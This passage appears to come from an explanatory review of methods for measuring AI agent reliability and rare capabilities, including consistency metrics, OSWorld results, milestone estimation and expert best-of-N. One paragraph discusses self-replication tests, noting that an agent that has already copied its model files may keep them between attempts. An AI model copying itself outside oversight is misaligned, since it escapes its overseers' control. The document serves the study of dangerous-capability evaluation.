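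Four readers spotted a mistake in the calculation, and the later version of the paper uses $(2\hat p-1)^2$ instead. Five successes or five failures still score 1, but four successes in five now score 0.36 and three score 0.04. The new formula doesn't reduce to the share of unanimous tasks. It has a smaller flaw because a few runs can agree by luck. An agent that succeeds exactly half the time should score 0, but it averages 0.2 with five runs.

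The correction also shows that consistency is hard to separate from ability. On a single task with yes-or-no results, the success rate completely determines the variation, so consistency can't be measured independently. If $\mu$ is the average success rate and $\tau^2$ is the variance of the success rates between tasks, the true average of the new measure is $(2\mu-1)^2+4\tau^2$. Two agents with the same average success rate can therefore differ on this measure only in how sharply their tasks divide into ones they can do and ones they can't.

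Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each model five times on 165 general-assistant tasks from the benchmark GAIA and on 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, after excluding 24 airline tasks that contained errors. Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but overall reliability improved only a little, with a moderate gain on τ-bench and a barely visible one on GAIA. Calibration (the match between stated confidence and actual success) and compliance with rules improved noticeably, while outcome consistency stayed low.

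This is good evidence that higher accuracy doesn't bring every kind of dependability, but weaker evidence that agents have become little more useful for unattended work. The overall score averages consistency, predictability and robustness, and most models were already close to the maximum on two of the three robustness measures, which left little room for improvement. The formula for outcome consistency also gives full marks to an agent that always fails. If an agent's success rate on every task rises from 10% to 50%, its consistency falls from 0.64 to 0, and returns to 0.64 only when the success rate reaches 90%. Smaller models often matched or beat larger ones on consistency. The researchers suggest this may be because larger models try more varied solutions, but consistent failure by the smaller models would produce the same pattern. Pass^k is the safer measure of whether an agent dependably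 gets the work done, because an agent that always fails scores zero.

### Why computer-use agents succeed once and then fail

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe et al., 2026) examines why agents that operate a desktop computer are inconsistent. On the benchmark OSWorld, an agent built on GPT-5 solved about 78% of tasks at least once in ten attempts, but only about 36% in all ten. It therefore solved about 42% of tasks in some attempts but not all.

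Randomness in the model's choice of words was not the main cause of inconsistent results between attempts. The researchers removed it for three smaller models by setting the temperature to 0 and using software that gives the same output however many requests it handles at once. The share of tasks solved in all three attempts rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for one model and from 15.2% to 20.5% for another, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for the third. All three models still solved some tasks on one attempt and not on another.

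Unclear instructions mattered more for the stronger models. When an instruction allows several readings and the grader accepts only one, an agent that varies its reading will pass some runs and fail others. The researchers rewrote the instructions to state what the grader required. They also tested letting the agent retry up to five times, either after hearing only that it had failed or after a simulated user explained what was wrong. The table shows the share of tasks solved in all three runs:

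| | Original instructions | Clearer instructions | Retries, told only of failure | Retries with an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.4% | 57.6% | 55.7% | 63.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.2% | 67.3% | 66.8% | 70.6% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 35.7% | 38.2% | 49.6% | 63.4% |

GPT-5 and Claude did slightly better with a single attempt and clear instructions than with up to five retries and no explanation. Some of the apparent unreliability therefore came from a mismatch between the instructions and the grader, which is a fault in the test. Real users will create the same mismatch, because they seldom write down everything they want. The last two columns are harder to apply to unattended work, because somebody has to know that the agent failed, and the simulated user drew its explanations from the benchmark's own evaluation.

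### Successes too rare to observe

Repeated trials become impractical when success is very rare. If an agent succeeds with probability $p$ on each trial, the expected number of trials up to the first success is $E = 1/p$. This follows from $E = 1+(1-p)E$, since the evaluator always runs one trial and, with probability $1-p$, it fails and the evaluator has to start again. If the success probability is 1 in 10,000, the first success takes 10,000 trials on average, and there is a 37% chance that the first 10,000 trials all fail.

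In 2024, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a way around this, the *milestone method*. They divided a task into steps that the agent must complete in order, and started separate trials at the beginning of each step, as if the agent had already done the earlier ones. The estimated success rate for the whole task is the product of the rates for the steps:

$$P(\text{task}) = P(M_1)\,P(M_2 \mid M_1)\cdots P(M_n \mid M_{n-1}).$$

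If an agent completes each of four steps 10% of the time, it completes the whole task on average once in 10,000 attempts, but an evaluator who tests each step separately can expect a success at each one after ten trials. Multiplying the steps' success rates also gives a more precise estimate of the task's success rate. For a task with two such steps, 100 trials of each step give a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points, compared with 1.0 for 100 attempts at the whole task.

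In *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) tested the method on ten tasks that agents could solve often enough to check the answer directly. They ran each full task and each milestone 100 times, mostly with GPT-4o. When a full run counted only if the agent submitted every intermediate answer in the right order, the estimates worked well, and the true success rate fell outside the 97.5% interval for only one task. When only the final answer counted, the true rate fell outside the interval for seven tasks, and the method consistently underestimated the agents.

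The milestone formula gave underestimates because agents found other routes to the answer. A crossword, for example, can be filled in from any corner. The formula estimates the chance of success by one prescribed route, and the researchers had chosen tasks that suited it, with each step depending on the one before. In a test for dangerous abilities, an underestimate is worse than an overestimate, so a low milestone estimate is reassuring only if the steps are unavoidable.

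An agent's chance of finishing a task also depends on what happens after a failure. In one of DeepMind's tasks, which had four milestones, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Ultra each failed all ten unaided trials at every milestone, or forty trials per model. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, calculated what this record implies for an agent that keeps trying. An agent that succeeds at each milestone 8.8% of the time would still have a 2.5% chance of failing forty trials in a row. It would complete all four milestones without a failure about once in 16,600 tries. If every failure sends it back to the start, it can try the task 166 times before its chance of having finished exceeds 1%.

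If the agent instead keeps each milestone it has passed, it needs only four successes in total, in any number of attempts. The chance of that is 0.8% in ten attempts at single milestones and 1.2% in eleven. The same forty failures therefore support a limit of 166 complete tries if the agent does not keep its milestones, but only ten attempts at single milestones if it does.

This also affects the self-replication tests. Outside a test, nobody resets the environment between attempts, so an agent that has transferred its model files but failed to start the copy may still have the files in place when it tries again. Its chance of succeeding within ten attempts could then be much higher than pass@10 from ten clean starts. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also assume that success rates measured from prepared starting points are at least as high as those in the real sequence, and that there is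 no other route to the goal. Højmark and colleagues' results give reason to doubt the second assumption in particular.

### Estimating rare success with an expert's help

For milestones that an agent never passes, Phuong and colleagues proposed the *expert best-of-N* method. At each step, the model produces $N$ possible next actions, and the evaluators rank them by the probability the model assigns to each. A human expert selects the first action on the list that should bring the agent closer to the goal. The agent takes that action, and the process repeats until the task is complete.

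The further down the list the expert has to go, the more help the agent has received. Choosing the action in position $i$ counts as $\log_2(i(i+1))$ bits of information, which corresponds to a probability of $1/(i(i+1))$. These probabilities are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, and they add up to 1 over all positions. If the expert chooses positions $i_1, \ldots, i_n$ over $n$ steps, the estimated chance that the agent would have succeeded alone is

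$$P(\text{task}) \approx \prod_{j=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i_j(i_j+1)}.$$

The method is flawed because every step halves the estimate, even when the agent needs no help and the expert always accepts its first action. An agent that would complete a 20-step task every time therefore gets an estimated success rate of about one in a million. In the test by Højmark and colleagues, the estimates were lower than the true success rates on the same ten tasks and barely correlated with them. The correct weight for each step would compare how likely the model was to take the chosen action with how likely the expert's procedure was to select it. That weight is close to 1 for an easy step, where nearly any action makes progress.

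The method also brings human intervention back into the trial. Unlike METR's overseers in 2023, the expert gives the agent information about the task at every step by rejecting actions that don't help, so a completed run is partly the expert's work. The method is also slow, because in a 30-step task with ten candidates per step, the expert may have to read up to 300 proposed actions for a single run. The record of the expert's choices can show where an agent gets stuck and how much guidance it needs, which suits an assisted evaluation, but it doesn't provide a usable estimate of how often the agent would succeed alone.
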